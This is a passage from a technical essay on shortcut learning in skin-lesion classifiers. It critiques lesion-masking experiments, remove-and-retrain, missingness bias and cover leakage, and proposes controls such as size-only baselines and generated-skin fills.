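The network's apparent lead over the doctors depends on comparing two different measures. Its AUC of 71.1% gives d ≈ 0.79 and a best balanced accuracy of about 65%, slightly below the doctors' 67%. The doctors' average sensitivity and specificity give d ≈ 0.90 and an AUC of about 74%, above the network's 71%. This doesn't show that the doctors were better, because the bell curves are an assumption and the two results come from different images.

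Bissoto and colleagues also compared the 67% with the 7-point checklist's 91.7% on the Atlas, which has the same problems.

A fair comparison would have doctors and the network judge the same lesions. HealthExec's *Deep learning outdoes even deeply experienced dermatologists* describes such a comparison by Brinker's team, in which a network trained on 12,378 archive images outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists on the same 100 images. But the lesions were visible in those images. To support the claim about covered images, researchers would need to take a network trained on covered images, test it on covered versions of the same 100, and compare its results with the doctors' at a matching sensitivity or specificity.

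None of this weakens the evidence that covered images predict the label. For that, the relevant comparison is with the 50% expected from chance.

### Scores that did not fall

If the network relied on the shape of the border, it should have scored clearly lower with box covers than with silhouette covers, which preserve that shape. Within ISIC, the averages for the two are 77.3% and 77.1%, a difference far smaller than the spread between runs. Bissoto and colleagues nevertheless wrote that performance dropped further with the box, and took this as a sign that the border is essential.

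This result has several possible explanations. The masks may be too rough to preserve the medically important details of the border. The network may have used the background instead of the outline, or it may have relied on the lesion's size, which either cover reveals.

The silhouette and box masks gave nearly equal scores, which counts against the explanation that the network used slivers of pigment left visible by tight masks. A box hides most of these slivers, so the score should have fallen if they had been the main source of information.

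Within ISIC, the large box then lowers performance by 6 points. The box hides both the size of most lesions and much of the surrounding skin, so the drop could come from losing either.

The results are stranger when the test images come from the Atlas instead of ISIC. The score falls by 2.8 points for unmodified images, 5.0 for silhouette covers and 5.8 for box covers, but rises by 0.4 for large-box covers. If the large-box network depended on peculiarities of the ISIC images, its score should have fallen the most.

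The shared bias that the researchers proposed would explain this, but colour patches and gel borders can't account for the scores on the Atlas, because Bissoto, Valle and Avila found neither there. Real medical information in the skin would also carry over between datasets, and so would anything about the lesion that the large box fails to hide.

The experiment's design may explain part of the pattern. The networks tested on the Atlas had trained on 2,594 images, about 43% more than those tested within ISIC, which probably raised all four of their scores. The mismatch between the ISIC masks and the network-generated Atlas masks would mainly hurt performance with the silhouette and box covers, because their shape depends on the mask. Mask errors may therefore have lowered those two scores to the level of the large-box score without lowering the large-box score much.

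Bissoto, Valle and Avila, from the original team, later repeated the experiment with an averaged background and found that the large-box score within ISIC dropped much closer to chance. In a 2020 talk, they concluded that networks trained on ordinary images are "less biased than previously thought", though still biased. Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues object in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) that the size of the lesion or its box predicts melanoma by itself, so the 2019 scores don't prove that the datasets are biased.

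## Retraining a network versus testing an existing one

In the 2019 experiment, every score on covered images came from a network that had trained only on covered images. Such scores bear directly on one question about shortcuts, but people often use them to answer two others as well. The three questions are:

1. Does the background predict the label in this dataset? A retraining test measures this.
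2. How does an existing network behave when someone hides the lesion? Test-time covering measures this.
3. How much does the existing network rely on the background when the lesion is visible? This matters most in a clinic, where nobody covers the lesion, and neither test is enough to answer it.

### A small example

A retraining test trains a new network on images with the lesion covered and measures its AUC on covered images. Test-time covering measures the AUC on covered images of an existing network that was trained on whole images. The existing network's reliance on the background is how much its output changes when the background changes and the lesion stays the same.

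Suppose that l is +1 for a lesion that looks malignant, −1 for one that looks benign and 0 for one that is covered. Similarly, b is +1 if there is a ruler next to the lesion, −1 if there isn't and 0 if the background is covered. In this invented dataset, every melanoma looks malignant and has a ruler, and every nevus looks benign and has none. The two cues are redundant, because either one is enough to get every label right. Here are the AUCs of three possible networks:

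| Network | Whole images | Lesion covered | Background covered | Backgrounds shuffled between patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = l | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| f = b | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f = 2l + b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A retraining test on this dataset would give an AUC of 1 no matter which of these networks a researcher was investigating, because the test doesn't use f.

Covering the lesion at test time does involve f, and it identifies the network that uses only the lesion. But f = b and f = 2l + b get the same perfect score. In a clinic that puts a ruler next to every lesion, f = b would call everything a melanoma, while 2l + b would still get every case right. Covering the lesion and the background separately can also mislead, because 2l + b loses nothing in either test. A researcher who looked only at the drops in score might conclude that it uses neither cue.

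This network could still cause harm. Real lesions are often ambiguous, so let l take any value from −1 to 1. When l is between −0.5 and 0.5, the ruler determines the sign of 2l + b. The network would be reliable on obvious lesions, but its answer would depend on the ruler for difficult ones, where a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion.

### Remove-and-retrain and its limits

Retraining on damaged images predates the dermoscopy experiment. In 2018, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to evaluate attribution maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to a network's decision. Earlier evaluations deleted the top-scoring pixels from the test images and ran the same network again. If accuracy fell, the cause could be the missing information or simply the odd appearance of an image full of holes. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*,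 describe how ROAR tries to avoid this problem:

1. Train a network on unmodified images and make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Delete a fixed share of pixels from each image, starting with the highest-scoring.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. A lower accuracy counts in the map's favour.

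The retraining test in dermoscopy uses a segmentation mask instead of an attribution map. This makes the test even less informative about an existing network, because a researcher can run it without training a network on whole photographs.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) reports that ROAR's inventors acknowledged retraining takes a lot of computation and that findings about the retrained network may not hold for the original. For example, a dermoscopy network trained on whole photographs might learn little about the background because the lesion is so useful for classification. A network retrained with every lesion hidden has only the background to learn from.

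Song and colleagues illustrate a related problem with an image of two pixels. A coin toss decides whether each pixel is 0 or 1, and the label is a copy of the first pixel. An attribution map that always marks the first pixel as important gets the best possible ROAR score, even if it is unrelated to the network it is meant to explain. The score depends on how much information about the label is left in the images, and the original network may have used other information. Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps for real photographs. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

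Redundant cues also make retraining scores hard to interpret. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, use a simplified two-image model to show that a retrained network needs only one pixel that distinguishes the classes, so its accuracy falls only once every such pixel is gone. We therefore can't treat retraining scores as shares of a total. With an AUC of 71% on covered lesions and 86% on whole images, the background might account for almost none of the whole-image network's performance, even though 71% is more than halfway from chance (50%) to 86%.

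A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed area. In dermoscopy, this is cover leakage. Park and colleagues describe two variants of ROAR that try to prevent it. ROAD fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to make the removed area harder to detect. EVAL-X trains a single stand-in network on images with random pixels hidden, so the pattern of missing pixels is unrelated to the label during training. Both work better for scattered pixels than for a gap the size of a lesion.

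If a retraining test gives an AUC near 0.5, the background could still be useful. The training set may have been too small, or the settings may have suited whole images better. The background may also help only in combination with the lesion. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that a lesion's colour relative to the surrounding skin matters for classifying it. If melanomas and nevi occurred on the same range of skin tones, skin tone alone would not predict the diagnosis, but a network would still need it to work out how dark a lesion is relative to the patient's skin.

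### Missingness bias

Covering the lesion at test time lets researchers test the existing network instead of a retrained stand-in, but the covered images are of a kind absent from its training set. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for errors caused by how researchers remove part of an image, rather than by the loss of what was there.

Jain and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet photographs by blacking out squares of 16 × 16 pixels and running ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. As they blacked out more squares, the network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. With a quarter of the image missing, its predictions were largely unrelated to the subject. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first, so the lost information can't have been the main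 cause.

When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels, a vision transformer was much less affected than ResNet-50. Leaving out the hidden area altogether worked better, but a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 doesn't allow this. It slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so researchers have to put something in every hole. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. It can process any number of tokens, so researchers can leave out the ones for the hidden area. With this method, the transformer mostly kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing.

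Jain and colleagues then trained new versions of both networks with half of the squares removed from each training image. This made the convolutional network far more stable and barely changed the transformer. They concluded that convolutional networks need retraining for this kind of test, but transformers don't if researchers leave out the tokens for the removed squares.

Most dermoscopy experiments have used convolutional networks. Jain and colleagues also found the bias in Inception-v3 and VGG16, and several of those experiments used these networks or close relatives. But a lesion cover is one large shape, not dozens of small squares, and the bias was weaker with very large squares. Their test on 21,634 everyday photographs containing people is a closer parallel. They removed the people and checked whether the networks still recognised the other objects. ResNet-50's predictions changed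 more than the transformer's, so larger holes cause problems too. The size of the effect could be quite different in dermoscopy, particularly because a black shape on skin looks more like a dark lesion than a crossword.

Changing the fill doesn't solve this. Jain and colleagues got similar results with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly make out the subject of a fully blurred photograph.

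Dropping tokens to hide a lesion also has drawbacks. Researchers have to drop every token whose square overlaps the mask, which removes up to 15 extra pixels of skin at the edge if the squares are 16 pixels wide. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network can still detect the gap's size and location.

Missingness bias can distort a score in either direction. If a black cover raises every melanoma score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but the network may now flag every image at its usual threshold. If the cover affects some images more than others, it can scramble the ranking and hide the network's use of the background. Researchers can check for this bias by leaving the lesion visible and putting a cover of the same size on healthy skin. If this changes the scores a lot, a change after covering the lesion is hard to interpret. Healthy skin may contain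 useful cues too, so researchers should repeat the check with the cover in several places.

### The full grid

Retraining and test-time covering fit into a grid of training conditions and test conditions:

| | Tested on whole images | Tested on covered images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole images | Ordinary performance | Test-time covering |
| Trained on covered images | Whether cues learned from the background still work with a lesion in view | Retraining test |

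The cells on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, use the same kind of image for training and testing. In the two off-diagonal cells, the network is tested on a kind of image it was not trained on.

The most useful comparison is between the two cells on the right, because both networks get the same test images. If the retrained network does well and the existing one is near chance, the background contains a cue that the existing network either doesn't use or can't use because of the cover. If both do well, the existing network can use what remains when the lesion is hidden, although it may not need to when the lesion is visible, as with 2l + b. If only the existing network does well, something probably went wrong in the retraining, since both had the same information.

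*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger grid of results for chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. The study used 93,203 X-rays from the PadChest collection and 1,345 eye photographs from the Chákṣu collection. The X-ray labels covered five conditions, including effusion (fluid around the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The eye photographs had labels for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

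Sourget and colleagues made five versions of each image: the whole image, the image with the lungs or disc hidden along their outline, the image with the same region hidden by a box, only the region inside the outline, and only the region inside the box. They trained a DenseNet-121 convolutional network on each version and tested each network on all five, which gives 25 combinations of training and test versions per condition.

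### Chest X-rays

When tested on the same type of image they were trained on, the networks all reached AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for effusion, including one whose images had a box over the lungs. For comparison, Sourget and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. It reached an AUC of 0.72 for effusion without any image. The pixels outside the lungs may reveal some of these facts, but the networks scored higher than that model did with the facts alone. A similar baseline for dermoscopy could use age, sex and body site.

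The off-diagonal scores are more surprising. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Mask of truth*, report how a network trained on whole X-rays detected effusion in altered ones:

| Test images | AUC for effusion |
|---|---|
| Lungs hidden | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut out along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only a box around the lungs | 0.91 |

A network trained on lung-only images scored at least 0.85 on such images, so they contain information that predicts effusion. The whole-image network may have failed to use it because images with everything outside the lungs removed were unfamiliar, so its failure doesn't establish that it ignores the lungs. Sourget and colleagues could identify this possibility only because they tested both networks on lung-only images.

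The 0.86 isn't purely a sign of shortcuts either. Effusion collects between the lung and the chest wall, and Sourget and colleagues note that it can remain visible when the cover follows the outline of the lungs. The box around the lungs includes this space and the heart, which may be why the score rose from 0.47 to 0.91. Visible fluid probably doesn't explain everything, though, because when they widened the cover on the lungs, the largest drop in score for most conditions came only after most of the image was covered.

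They also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to label 75 of the X-rays. The images with the lungs hidden contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found 2. One was an enlarged heart that the cover had left in view. This suggests that the network used features that doctors don't usually look for. But they tested only one person, who did not know the direction of the beam and found even whole images difficult. A count of detected cases also can't be compared with an AUC, because a cautious reader may notice something suspicious without being confident enough to name a condition.

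Sourget and colleagues looked for the network's cues in whole images with SHAP, an attribution method that hides pieces of an image in many combinations and measures how the prediction changes. Their examples for cardiomegaly show the network using a pacemaker in one image and the heart in another. These cues could be redundant, because an enlarged heart and a pacemaker can occur together. But missingness bias can affect SHAP's results, because SHAP also hides parts of the image, at least as they used it.

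Another approach was to compare the network's internal representations of whole and altered images. Representations of images without lungs were more similar to those of whole images (0.90, where 1 means they point in the same direction) than representations of lung-only images were (0.76). Sourget and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference, since hiding the lungs may leave more of the original pixels in place than showing only the lungs does.

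### Eye photographs and external tests

The glaucoma scores looked much more like those of a network using the relevant part of the image. The first column of scores below comes from the diagonal of the grid. For the other two columns, Sourget and colleagues tested the same networks on whole images from other collections, with 18,000 eye photographs and 22,004 chest X-rays.

| Training images | Glaucoma, same collection and same kind of image | Glaucoma, external whole images | Effusion, external whole images |
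|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Region hidden, outline | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Region hidden, box | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Region only, outline | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Region only, box | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

On Chákṣu, the networks did little or no better than guessing with the disc hidden, and they scored best with the disc alone. This result doesn't hold for all eye photographs, since Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hemelings and colleagues in which networks detected glaucoma well without the disc. Chákṣu is also fairly small, and the 0.44 shows how far a score can be from 0.5 when there is probably little to learn.

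Sourget and colleagues expected the networks trained without the lungs or disc to do badly on external images, because shortcuts often don't carry over between hospitals. They did, but so did most of the networks trained on the lungs or disc alone. The network that had scored 0.78 for glaucoma fell to 0.53.

The external images came from different hospitals, and they were also whole, which was unfamiliar to every network except the one trained on whole images. To separate these two effects, researchers would need to cover the external images in the same way as the training images. Bissoto and colleagues did this in 2019 with the Atlas, and the large-box score held up.

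### The missing cells in dermoscopy

A brief search found no dermoscopy study that reports this grid, or even the result of hiding the lesion from a network trained on whole photographs. Most of the studies it did find are on the diagonal, with each network trained and tested on the same kind of image. Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2021), in *Crop it, but not too much*, compared nine ways of masking and cropping, but trained separate networks for each. Mahbod and colleagues and Bolelli and colleagues also matched their training and test images. Donde applied a network trained on lesion-only images to whole ones, but first trained it further on whole images, so this was not a true off-diagonal test.

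The closest example is a side experiment in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (Maron, Hekler and colleagues, 2021). They had trained networks to tell melanomas from nevi in whole photographs, some on HAM10000 and others on images from the 2017 ISIC challenge. The HAM10000 networks did poorly on PH2, a Portuguese dataset in which most images have black corners. Maron and colleagues suspected that the corners were the cause, so they cropped them out by hand and tested the same networks on the cropped images.

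| Training set | Sensitivity, original → cropped | Specificity, original → cropped |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 95.5% → 93.5% | 30.9% → 65.8% |
| ISIC 2017 | 82.0% → 67.5% | 85.4% → 89.4% |

This experiment comes closer than either covering test to measuring reliance on the background because the lesion stayed visible, but it tests only one artefact. Without the corners, both groups of networks called fewer lesions melanoma. The HAM10000 networks improved a lot, since they had misclassified 69% of the nevi. The ISIC networks became worse overall because they missed many more melanomas.

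Maron and colleagues think both groups had learned to associate black corners with melanoma. They also point out that cropping changes the resolution, can distort the image and may cut off part of the lesion. Cropping a similar amount from images without black corners would help show how much of the change comes from the cropping itself.

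## What the size, shape and position of the cover reveal

The 2019 networks may have scored 71% on large-box images by using the background. The main alternative explanation is cover leakage, in which the size, shape or position of the cover reveals the label.

### An equation for cover leakage

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an equation for how the shape of a removed area affects a retraining score. The paper studies remove-and-retrain, but the equation applies to any cover. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of the images show melanomas, the label has one bit of uncertainty, and a cue that always identifies the melanomas removes all of it.

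With M for the cover (its exact size, shape and position), x′ for the covered image and C for the label, the equation is

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side is all the information about the diagnosis in the covered image, so it limits what a retrained network can achieve. The terms on the right are:

- I(x′; C | M), the background information, which is what the remaining pixels add for someone who already knows the cover.
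- I(M; C), the cover information, which is what the cover would predict with no photograph around it.
- I(M; C | x′), a correction, which is what someone looking at the covered image would still gain from learning exactly where the cover is.

A black box over a mole is visible in the image, so learning its coordinates adds nothing. The correction is therefore zero, and the covered image contains all the cover information. Rong and colleagues show that this happens whenever the cover can be reconstructed from the image. Black covers in dermoscopy come very close to meeting this condition, with occasional exceptions such as a silhouette that runs into a dark corner.

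Suppose that half of the images are melanomas, that 80% of melanomas and 20% of nevi are large enough to need a big box, and that the surrounding skin has no connection with the diagnosis. The numbers are invented:

| | Black boxes | A fill that nobody can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Background information | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Cover information | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Correction | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |
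| Information in the covered image | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| Best possible AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When black boxes cover the lesions, a network can score 0.80 by classifying every image with a large box as melanoma. A researcher who forgot that box size is a cue would wrongly attribute this score to shortcuts in the background, which contains no useful information.

Leakage can be this severe with real images too. Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network only on black-and-white maps showing which pixels an attribution method had selected. With one method's maps, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full photographs. Lesion masks probably leak less because they only follow the lesion, whereas an attribution map comes from a network that has already classified the photograph and can reflect that network's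 answer.

The background information in the equation depends on what the cover already reveals, so the equation doesn't cleanly separate a score into "cover" and "background". If clinics placed rulers next to every large lesion and no others, the rulers would predict melanoma by themselves but add nothing once the size of the box was known. The background information would then be zero, even though a classifier could use the rulers as a shortcut.

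### Lesion size as a predictor

Bolelli and colleagues measured how well the cover's size alone predicts melanoma. They used the share of each image that the cover would hide directly as the melanoma score. A network drew the masks, but no network classified the images. They tested this on 10,426 images from the combined ISIC 2019 and 2020 sets and 25,849 from the University Hospital of Modena.

| AUC from the share of the image hidden | ISIC 2019–2020 | Modena |
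|---|---|---|
| Silhouette cover | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Box cover | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Large-box cover | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The large box still predicts melanoma because it doesn't hide the size of very large lesions. It covers 70% of most images and differs only for those lesions. At the threshold that Bolelli and colleagues chose, the large-box measure flagged 40% of the melanomas and 17% of the other lesions. A yes-or-no answer with those rates has an AUC of (0.40 + 0.83) / 2 ≈ 0.61, close to the measure's full AUC of 0.62. Nearly all of the predictive power therefore seems to come from whether the lesion was too big for the standard box.

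The leak may have been smaller in 2019 because Bolelli and colleagues cropped each photograph to a central square. Cropping makes a lesion fill more of the frame than squeezing the whole photograph into a square does, so more lesions would be larger than the standard box.

They use these figures to argue that the 2019 experiment doesn't prove the ISIC data are biased, because the networks may have relied on lesion size. But 0.62 is well below the network's 71.1%, so size may explain only part of the result.

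They also trained two networks on the black-and-white masks alone. On the ISIC test images these reached AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85, far above the 0.72 for area, so the networks must have used information in the outlines or positions. On the Modena images they scored 0.70 and 0.69, no better than area alone. The masks may have been worse there, or the networks may have learned patterns specific to the ISIC collection. Melanomas are far more common in the 2019 images than in the 2020 ones, so any difference in framing between the two sets would help a network predict the label from a mask.

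Apparent size seems to matter much less when the lesion is visible. In another experiment, Bolelli and colleagues cropped or padded every image so that the lesion filled 80% of it. One network's AUC went from 0.967 to 0.972 and the other's from 0.957 to 0.955. Cropping also shows small lesions in more detail, which may have made up for losing the size cue. Even so, results on covered images don't establish that ordinary classifiers depend on size.

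### Real size and apparent size

Diameter is one of the ABCDE criteria, so a network that uses size could be doing what a dermatologist does. But dermatologists measure in millimetres, and a cover only shows how much of the frame the lesion fills. For a round lesion of diameter d in a square field of view of width w,

share of image = πd² / (4w²)

A 5 mm mole in a 10 mm field and a 10 mm melanoma in a 20 mm field both fill 19.6% of the image. Their covers are identical, although only the melanoma exceeds the 6 mm diameter limit.

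The best argument for treating apparent size as a medical sign is that it predicted melanoma about as well in Modena as in the ISIC data. A shortcut would be more likely to fail on another hospital's images. However, photographers at different hospitals may share habits, such as moving closer to a lesion that worries them. Bissoto, Valle and Avila accept that size is a valid sign but point out that no guidelines keep it comparable between images. Bolelli and colleagues note that magnification varies and often goes unrecorded. They suspect that the pattern may be due more to the difficulty of fitting a whole malignant lesion into the frame than to its diameter.

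The Atlas could help settle this because it includes each lesion's clinical diameter, as Bissoto and colleagues mention in their 2019 slides. Researchers could match melanomas with benign lesions of the same real diameter and calculate the AUC of apparent size within the matched pairs. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that apparent size is mostly a proxy for real size, while a clearly higher one would point to framing.

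Other features of the cover may have nothing to do with the disease. If software squeezes a 4:3 photograph into a square, a round lesion becomes an oval a third taller than it is wide, so the shape of the cover can identify the camera format. Bissoto, Valle and Avila trained a network on images with a box over the lesion and the background erased, then looked at which images it treated as similar. It grouped together photographs that had contained colour patches, even though the patches were no longer visible, apparently because the lesions sat in the left part of the frame. Colour patches in the ISIC data are associated with benign lesions, so a network could also use the cover's position as a sign that a lesion is benign.

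This weakens the defence of the ISIC data as well as the original accusation. Even if a network got its whole score from the cover, that score could still be due to an artefact.

### The 2020 rerun

Researchers can find out how much the background contributes by erasing it and keeping the covers. Bissoto, Valle and Avila did this in 2020 by repeating the 2019 experiment with the average training image as the background. They used the same network architecture, training settings and data splits, and again trained a separate network for each type of image.

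| AUC (%) | Real background | Averaged background | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, silhouette cover | 77.3 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 1.6 | −4.6 |
| ISIC, box cover | 77.1 ± 1.8 | 67.0 ± 2.5 | −10.1 |
| ISIC, large-box cover | 71.1 ± 1.6 | 59.8 ± 2.1 | −11.3 |
| Atlas, silhouette cover | 72.3 ± 1.1 | 69.0 ± 1.1 | −3.3 |
| Atlas, box cover | 71.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 3.9 | −4.1 |
| Atlas, large-box cover | 71.5 ± 0.7 | 64.1 ± 0.3 | −7.4 |

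The geometry of the cover seems to be the only patient-specific information in the images with an averaged background. The paper supports this reading, since it describes the new background as "non-informative" and the same in every image. But the order of the steps matters, and the paper doesn't state whether the researchers covered the lesion before or after they replaced the background.

The three kinds of cover gave scores of 72.7%, 67.0% and 59.8%, so the researchers can't have covered the lesion first and then replaced everything outside the segmentation mask. That order would have turned the parts of the box outside the mask back into averaged skin, leaving only a black silhouette. All three covers would then have produced the same images and roughly the same scores. If the researchers replaced the background first, or replaced only the pixels outside the cover, no real pixels would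 remain. Anyone repeating the experiment should still confirm the order in the released code.

On that reading, the cover alone predicts melanoma. The lowest score, 59.8%, comes from about 778 test images per split and is almost four standard errors above chance by the usual approximation. The outline also helps on ISIC, where silhouettes score 5.7 points higher than boxes once the background is removed. The two scored almost the same with real skin around them, possibly because the skin made the outline redundant. On the Atlas the gap is only 1.8 points, too small to interpret given the spread of the box scores.

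The cover doesn't account for all of the performance, because restoring the real pixels raised the large-box score by 11.3 points on ISIC and 7.4 on the Atlas. The researchers' comparison of similar images supports this. Networks trained on box covers grouped images by the size and position of the lesion, while those given the real background also grouped them by hair, dark corners and the colour of patches. This comparison is only illustrative, because the researchers picked the example images themselves.

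The restored pixels aren't all healthy skin, either. A tight mask can leave some of the lesion's pigment exposed, and replacing everything outside the mask removes that pigment too. This loss could explain some of the drop for silhouette covers. It is less likely to explain the drop for the large box, which has a wider margin.

### How much the background adds

It is tempting to divide the large-box score on ISIC into 9.8 points from the cover and 11.3 from the background. But AUC points don't add up like this. On the earlier bell-curve assumption, with d as the distance between the curves for melanomas and benign lesions, two independent cues combine as

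d(both)² = d(cover)² + d²

The cover's AUC of 59.8% corresponds to d ≈ 0.35, and the AUC of 71.1% for the cover and background together corresponds to d ≈ 0.79. The background alone must then have d ≈ 0.70, or an AUC of 69%. So the cover alone would score 10 points above chance and the background alone 19, but the two together would score only 21.

The 69% is an illustration, not an estimate. The same calculation gives 67% for the background around silhouettes and 72% around boxes, even though a silhouette leaves more skin visible. The cues probably aren't independent, and differences in how well each network trained could also distort the figures.

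The numbers from the two papers can't be combined either, even though the size-only AUC of 0.62 looks close to the 59.8% for geometry. Bissoto, Valle and Avila used 2,594 images with three diagnoses, while Bolelli and colleagues used 57,964 images with a much wider range of lesions. Subtracting 62 from 71.1 would therefore mix the effect of the background with the differences between the datasets.

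For the ordinary box cover, area alone scored 0.72 in one paper, while a network that could see the cover's whole geometry scored 67.0% in the other. The difference may come from the datasets, or the network may have learned the geometry badly from about 1,800 training images. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), on a similar leak in image segmentation, notes that a model trained on part of the input gives only a lower bound on the information in that part. If the 2020 networks missed some of what the covers reveal, the gap between 59.8% and 71.1% overstates how much the background adds.

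Even so, the rerun is better evidence about the background than the original 71.1%, because it holds the covers, images and splits constant. Bolelli and colleagues cite the 2019 experiment but not the rerun. Their objection is strong against the 2019 experiment but much weaker against the rerun, although the background could still be useful partly because it contains medically relevant skin.

### Changing the size of the cover

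These tests all measure what information is available. Researchers can test whether a particular network uses the cover's size by changing the size and checking how the network's predictions change. Sourget and colleagues did this with the Chákṣu eye photographs. The proportions of structures within the optic disc can indicate glaucoma, but the size of the disc alone does not.

The researchers enlarged the masks in the test images for one group at a time, either the healthy eyes or the eyes with glaucoma. For the network trained with the disc hidden, larger covers on the glaucoma images raised the AUC until the dilation setting reached 150, after which it fell. A larger cover leaves fewer real pixels, so extra background information can't explain the rise. The network was evidently responding to the size of the black area. For the network trained on the disc alone, the AUC reached 1.0 at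 the smallest setting, 5, and stayed there up to 500. This result is harder to interpret because enlarging this mask also reveals more of the eye.

The experiment shows that these networks are sensitive to size, but it does not show how much of their original scores came from size. The researchers enlarged the masks for only one diagnosis, which made the link between size and label much stronger than in the real images.

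A version for dermoscopy could avoid this by giving every test image the same series of covers, starting with one just large enough to hide the lesion. If the average melanoma score rises steadily with the size of the cover, the network treats large covers as a sign of cancer. If the score stays flat, that would suggest that size has little effect on it, at least within that range.

### Controls on the cover

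A size-only baseline takes a few minutes. The researcher follows Bolelli and colleagues in ranking images by the area of the cover and calculating the AUC, but uses the test images from the main experiment. A fuller version fits a small statistical model to the cover's width, height and distance from the centre, using only the training images. If the network does no better on covered images than this model does, its score is no evidence that the background matters. If it does better, the reason may be the background or details of the outline that the model left out.

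A geometry-only network can pick up those details. It trains on the same covers, drawn on an identical background in every image, with the same splits and settings as the main experiment. The 2020 rerun amounts to this control. The useful result is the difference in AUC between this network and the main experiment's network on the same test images, with an uncertainty range from repeatedly resampling those images.

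*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar control on brain scans. Skull-stripping, which deletes everything outside the brain, raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers reduced the stripped scans to black and white at three brightness thresholds, removing most of the texture, the networks still scored 0.78 to 0.82. The researchers concluded that the networks were using the contour created by the stripping. But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the contour may also contain a real sign of the disease, just as a lesion's outline may. A geometry-only network can't separate such a sign from an artifact of the stripping or masking.

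Using one fixed cover for all images reduces the cover information to exactly zero, because a cover that never varies can't predict anything. Nunnari and colleagues applied one fixed rectangle to every dermoscopic image to hide the border of the photograph. This test would instead hide the centre and leave a frame of skin. However, large lesions would extend beyond the cover, and more of them are melanomas. Excluding them would make the sample less representative. Judging by the figures from Bolelli and colleagues, a cover of about 70% could mean losing around 40% of the melanomas. Rescaling all lesions to one size would avoid this loss, but enlarged images of small lesions would be blurrier, and the blur could reveal the original size.

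One way to keep the variety of the covers without letting them predict the diagnosis is to pair each melanoma with a benign lesion and cover both images, in the same position, with the smallest rectangle that contains both lesions. Every cover then appears once with each label. Simply swapping the two covers would not work, because a small nevus's cover would leave most of a large melanoma visible. The researcher should make the pairs separately within the training and test sets, and choose lesions of similar size and position so that the shared rectangle hides as little skin as possible. This control discards many benign images, and it can miss background cues that correlate with lesion size, like the rulers in the earlier example.

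The remaining option is to fill the covered area in a way that hides its outline. This leaves the cover information in the equation unchanged but makes the correction large enough to cancel it. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD's noisy blend of neighbouring pixels for this purpose, but it works better for scattered pixels than for a hole the size of a lesion.

Generated skin is more promising for large holes. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) describes using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to replace lesions with healthy skin. The researchers widened and blurred the edges of the masks so the new skin would blend in. After human review, they kept 309 of 334 images and rejected the rest for visible flaws. In a covering test, such a review could introduce bias if large lesions failed more often, so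 the comparison with unmodified images should use only the lesions that passed.

Generated skin that looks convincing may still have a texture that a network can recognise. Rong and colleagues checked their fills by training a small network to tell original pixels from filled ones. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was a single fixed colour and many more with the blended fill. The same check would work on generated skin. If a detector can find the edges of the filled area, the classifier might too, and its score could then reflect the cover's size, shape and position.

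Researchers can also change how a convolutional network processes the covered area. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proposes layer masking, which applies the mask to the network's intermediate layers as well, so that it processes only the visible pixels. This greatly reduced the influence of the mask's shape and colour on the output. The paper also argues that data augmentation is not enough to stop networks from relying on mask shape. In the 2019 experiment, for example, random flips and rotations would have randomised the direction in which a cover was off-centre but left its size almost unchanged.

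## Removing the background instead of the lesion

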